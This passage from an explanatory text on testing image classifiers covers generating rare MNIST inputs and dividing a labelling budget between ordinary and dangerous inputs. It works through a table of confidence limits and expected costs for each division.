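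The generator is much faster than drawing random codes and keeping the rare ones. For the rarest MNIST group, random drawing generated 1.5 billion codes in an hour, kept 158,000 and covered 88% of the combinations. The generator covered all of them with about 16,000 pictures in 74 seconds. But this baseline is weak, because a tester could make every code rare enough by picking a random direction from the centre and then a random distance within the chosen range. The comparison is fairer for typical inputs, because few random codes are discarded. For those inputs, random drawing needed 3.3 to 7.2 times as many tests as the generator to cover every combination.

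### Dividing a test budget

In one experiment, Dola and colleagues combined typical and rare MNIST pictures, and the combined set had a wider variety of slants, stroke shapes and brightness than either set alone. But the combined set also had about twice as many pictures, so this result doesn't show how to divide a fixed testing budget between the two kinds. A more useful result is that the rare set was more varied than the typical set, although it was only about 10% larger.

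The best division depends on how much rare failures cost. Suppose 99% of the inputs to a system are ordinary, with a cost of 1 per failure, and 1% are dangerous, with a cost of 100. The tester can label 6,000 inputs, and none of them fails. The table gives the highest failure rate that would be consistent with this result in each group, at 95% confidence, and the expected cost per input if both rates were that high:

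| Division of the tests | Limit, ordinary inputs | Limit, dangerous inputs | Expected cost at both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use (5,940 and 60) | 0.05% | 4.9% | 0.049 |
| Equal (3,000 and 3,000) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.002 |

The equal division doubles the limit for ordinary inputs but reduces the possible cost by a factor of about 25. It is also close to the best division, which gives each group tests in proportion to

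√(share of use × cost of a failure)

If the harm from a dangerous failure were rated 10,000 instead of 100, about 91% of the tests should go to the dangerous group. If failures in both groups were equally harmful and the tester trusted the profile, it would be better to draw tests from the profile at random, because all 6,000 results would then count towards a single limit on the failure probability.

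The equal division also protects against an error in the profile. If dangerous inputs actually made up 3% of use, the possible loss would rise only to 0.004.

Real examples may be hard to find. Collecting 3,000 inputs of a kind that makes up 1% of use takes about 300,000 records, and collecting 3,000 of a kind that occurs once in a million inputs takes three billion. The tester then has to rely on simulated or generated inputs, and a limit based on those is reliable only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

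These limits apply only to the model that passed the tests, so it makes sense to look for failures first, starting with likely inputs and then moving to rare combinations. To reduce labelling, people could check only the generated pictures on which two networks disagree. After the repairs, the tester can draw fresh inputs from both groups to measure the failures that remain.
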